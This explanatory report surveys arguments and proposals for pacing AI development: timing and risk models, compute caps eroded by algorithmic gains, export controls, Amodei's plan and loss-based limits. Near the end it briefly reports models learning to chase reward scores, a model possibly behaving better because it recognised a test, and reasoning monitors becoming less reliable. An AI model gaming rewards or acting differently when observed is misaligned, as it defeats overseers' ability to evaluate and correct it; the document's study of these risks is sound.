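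Bostrom's argument gives a reason to want faster progress now. If the system would normally be five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best plan by his reckoning is to reach it as soon as possible and pause for 1.3 years before launching, which is still 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if developers do pause. If competition prevents that, people get the faster approach without the safety work that justified it. Bostrom recognises that nobody fully controls the timing, and he does not recommend a particular policy.

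In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Other commenters pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects as one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

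### How much risk economic growth is worth

Jones counts future people as well as those alive today. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He describes the risk figure as made up.

By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. Jones finds that society should keep using AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive.

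How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio is 5, which the United States has already passed, so society should not use the AI at all.

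With γ at 2, welfare has a ceiling:

welfare = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption relative to today's level. Welfare is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if consumption is infinite. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth, so it cannot justify much risk of extinction.

In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and calculates the highest risk worth taking.

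| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Medical progress raises the limits so much because the ceiling on the benefits of wealth does not apply to longer lives. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, less discounting lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse would set lower limits.

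Like Bostrom's 97%, these limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If the risk today is 20%, γ is 2, and AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, because the risk is below the 29% limit. But in the same model, waiting five years is better still if it lowers the risk to less than about 18.7%. Jones recognises that delay may be the best choice while safety work can still reduce the risk, but he leaves delay out of his calculations. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

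### Reaching advanced AI and reaching it soon

Much of the case for continuing is about the value of having advanced AI at all. Keeping compute growing at its present rate is worth less than that, because humanity's only loss from slower growth would come from getting advanced AI later.

| Reason for continuing | What a one-year delay costs |
|---|---|
| Saving people alive today from disease and ageing | Up to 0.77% of them |
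| Protection from other catastrophes | One more year of background risk, 0.1% in the earlier example |
| Avoiding permanent stagnation | Almost nothing, unless the delay becomes permanent |
| Creating a vast number of future lives | About a billionth of the total |

The last two are strong reasons to build advanced AI eventually, but they give almost no reason to hurry. *Speeding up development*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar distinction that Beckstead drew in 2013 between speeding up progress and changing the path it takes. Lowering existential risk belongs to the second category.

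Stagnation becomes an argument against slowing if a temporary slowdown could turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom considers this possible, especially under a strict global agreement that left nowhere for AI development to continue. Suppose a slowdown lowers extinction risk by five percentage points but has a 2% chance of preventing advanced AI forever. Even if losing advanced AI forever were as bad as extinction, the slowdown would still have a net benefit equivalent to lowering extinction risk by about three points. Under the same assumption, the slowdown would do more harm than good if the chance of a permanent ban were above 5%.

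Slower growth in compute would normally postpone advanced AI without ruling it out. If advanced AI needs another thousandfold increase in effective compute, reaching it would take about two and a half years with compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x. If spending on compute levelled off, it would take nearly five years with algorithms improving at the same pace, or about 11 if they slowed as much as compute did. That delay of roughly two to nine years would have to lower extinction risk by about 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points to benefit people alive today, even if AI would end all death. On Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, which counts future generations equally, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. If the slowdown did not make AI safer, it would be a loss on either calculation.

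## Whether limiting compute would slow AI

The benefits and drawbacks of slowing AI matter in practice only if someone can slow it, and most proposals for doing so rely in some way on chips. A government can slow progress by restricting compute if progress needs ever more of it. But if developers can keep improving their models with the chips they already have, a cap would be expensive and AI would still advance.

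### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Anyone who reads about a better algorithm can copy it, but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Governments with influence over these companies can decide who gets chips.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, a 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 32,000 of them. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, they would draw about 36 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. But a run of 1e24 FLOP needs only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce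 a limit that low.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and monitor those above 1e22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and about five years to reach 1e24.

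The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, even though these would soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden rather than on their share of the world's total.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

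If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after t years a limit of 1e24 FLOP allows models that would have needed 1e24 × 3^t FLOP at the start. Holding capability constant would require lowering the limit to 1e24 / 3^t FLOP.

| Years since the limit began | What a 1e24 FLOP run is worth, in the starting year's methods | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3e24 | 3.3e23 |
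| 2 | 9e24 | 1.1e23 |
| 3 | 2.7e25 | 3.7e22 |
| 5 | 2.4e26 | 4.1e21 |
| 10 | 5.9e28 | 1.7e19 |

To keep the same effect, the limit would have to fall by a factor of ten every 2.1 years. The restriction on unmonitored chips weakens just as fast. After three years, 16 chips that once needed five years to train a model of a given quality could do it in about 67 days. After nearly six years, the limit would have to be about 2e21 FLOP, which a good gaming computer could perform in a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

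The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year is uncertain, and a cap on compute would probably change the rate. At the 1.6x a year that Gundlach reported for the NanoGPT speedrun, making up for a tenfold loss of compute would take nearly five years. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, it would take one year. Under a cap, researchers would gain little from methods that help only in large runs, but they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

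Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A government that expected a compute limit to weaken steadily might get no warning of the next such discovery.

One response is to keep lowering the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to do this. Scher and colleagues go further and would control research as well as chips, banning work that leads towards superintelligence. They consider the ban unattractive but necessary, because developers could otherwise keep advancing AI through better algorithms.

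### Laws that already use a compute threshold

The same erosion affects laws that use compute only to decide which models need safety rules. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 1e26 FLOP. Most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some at the frontier. McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 1e25 FLOP instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

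David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold could burden small developers and help richer ones. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at around 1e27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. By McCandlish's figures, a model can reach the frontier with far less compute. At $2 an hour for each H100, a 1e25 FLOP run would cost about $14 million, so the threshold would not affect hobbyists and most universities but could apply to a well-funded start-up. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, lowering the threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 would offset only about two years of improvement.

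### Gains from reinforcement learning and inference

A limit that covers only pretraining would miss gains like those from GPT-4o to o3, which came almost entirely from later training. A limit on all training compute would also cover reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run the finished model. A developer with plenty of chips could still let a model trained under the limit reason for longer, or run many copies of it.

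Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. The same applies to a model that can do much of AI research, since it could find better algorithms to make up for missing hardware. A year after they published their plan in November 2025, METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, so it may already be harder to slow progress by limiting training alone.

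### What happens when a limit ends

A limit on training runs does not stop companies from buying chips. Suppose an agreement holds the largest runs at their present size for three years, while the world's stock of chips doubles annually and algorithms improve threefold. When the agreement ends, developers could immediately train with eight times as much compute. Effective compute has recently grown 16x a year, so an eightfold jump equals about nine months of growth at that rate. Better algorithms would not add to the jump, because developers would already have been using them in their capped runs.

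If the agreement had limited capability instead of compute, developers would also have three years of better methods they had not been able to use to advance the frontier. Effective compute would then jump by a factor of 8 × 27, or 216, nearly two years of ordinary growth at once.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that unused methods could leak or be stolen while the limit is in place, and that a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They still think a temporary limit can help, because a later jump does harm overall only if it outweighs the time gained. Governments could also raise the limit gradually.

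A very low limit leaves the most room for a sudden jump in compute. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow, and the chips for such a run would still exist under their plan. They recognise that a country might break the agreement and advance before others could react. If the chips and the factories were dismantled, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they expect inspections and the threat of enforcement to be enough to prevent violations.

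### What export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of what happens when developers have fewer chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, that ratio alone should put Chinese developers about nine and a half months behind.

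The actual gap seems to be somewhat smaller. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up if the United States paused, and in October 2026 Parrack still described the American lead in research as a few months. Chinese developers have also trained strong models with modest amounts of compute. DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding in early 2025, took about 4e24 FLOP to train, a fifth as much as GPT-4.

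Chinese developers' progress under export controls does not show that chips matter little. They could learn from published American methods and train on the output of American models, and some of them rented chips abroad that they could not import. The controls therefore test how well a follower does with fewer chips when it can copy a better-supplied leader. Under a worldwide limit, nobody would have such a leader to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

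In November 2026 the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule took effect on November 19 and also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

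The effect on a Chinese developer will depend on how it has used rented chips. A company that lost three-quarters of its compute, but then increased its compute at the same rate as before, would fall about six months further behind and afterwards improve at its old pace. A company that had relied on renting more chips abroad each year would continue to progress more slowly. If the rule holds, the gap between American and Chinese models over the next year or two will be better evidence of how much chips matter.

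The controls also affect how much the United States can slow down without falling behind. Parrack thinks it has room to slow down because, as AI improves, a lead in compute increasingly becomes a lead in researchers and workers. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies compete with each other. Amodei also wants to combine slower development with strict export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three chip bills he supports.

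### Amodei's plan and how much delay it would bring

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei said explicitly that companies would continue training models.

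In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

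Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used their model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. Larsen and Dean, of the same group, estimated the effect of their proposal to cap the share of compute that companies use for research into more capable AI.

| Measure | Milestone it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
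| 14-day waiting period for every new model | AI does all AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | AI does nearly all office work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | AI does all AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | AI does nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

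A six-week wait would delay Anthropic by an estimated two or three days, largely because its research would continue. Anthropic can use the time to find better methods, which will benefit the model it eventually trains. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. He also wants longer waiting periods, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

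The estimated effect of the cap on research compute is easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to develop more capable AI. Cutting this share to 15% would leave less than a quarter as much compute for that work. OpenAI's total capacity grew roughly three- to fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, depending on whether one counts electricity or chips. At that rate, the cut would set research compute back by about 1 to 1.3 years of growth. The company could use the other 85% for its customers and for safety work, so the cap would cost it less than leaving chips idle.

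All these figures assume that research depends on compute roughly as the forecasters model it. If AI researchers could make up for running fewer experiments, the cap would gain less time. The forecasts are also very uncertain, and come from people who favour a much longer slowdown.

Companies would also have to prove they were complying. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log every job their chips run, and an outside auditor would check the record. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic version could not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

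*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even rules that do not mention compute would need such records. For example, a company could promise to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, then use it on unmonitored chips. Counting compute could therefore remain important for enforcement even if the size of a training run became a poor guide to capability.

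### A limit based on loss

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so better algorithms would not weaken a limit on loss in the way they weaken a limit on FLOP. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis than FLOP for pacing AI development, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects this practice to become less reliable as models approach a loss of 0.70, which OpenAI's released models could reach within months if they keep improving at their 2026 pace.

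Kaplan agrees that companies need shared ways to slow down, but has three objections to limiting models by their loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around the limit. They could make a model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse, by changing the end of the training schedule or training the model on a task other than predicting the next token. Customers do not choose models by their loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a broad test of capability, however, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could more easily detect. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the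 letter Z, which could be very capable and still have an infinite loss on ordinary text. They think auditors would catch anything that blatant, but that it might often be unclear what counts as cheating.

His third objection is that the limit could make AI less safe by pushing companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unwanted ways. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through later training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

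Stronger base models carry their own danger, because they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning, but also test the finished model, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up research and how involved people remain.

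Comparing companies would be difficult too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit than equally good OpenAI models. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of documents would solve this problem, but not Kaplan's.

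Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a wider set of rules. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, so that unused methods don't accumulate while the limit lasts.

### An international halt

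The purpose of a halt would be to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades, and they would lift the restrictions only after alignment research had a record of several years' success and governments had strong protection against misuse. Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks AI can be made safe and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which he thinks would probably require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter.

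Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. To enforce the ban, governments would check on these people through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors would make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's projects directly.

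Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such powers could help authoritarian governments and that the United States would give up its lead. They consider both preferable to a race that might leave a few people, or nobody, in control of superintelligence. They say the political will for a halt does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Each year of waiting would make the halt harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more chips to find and any they missed could run better algorithms.
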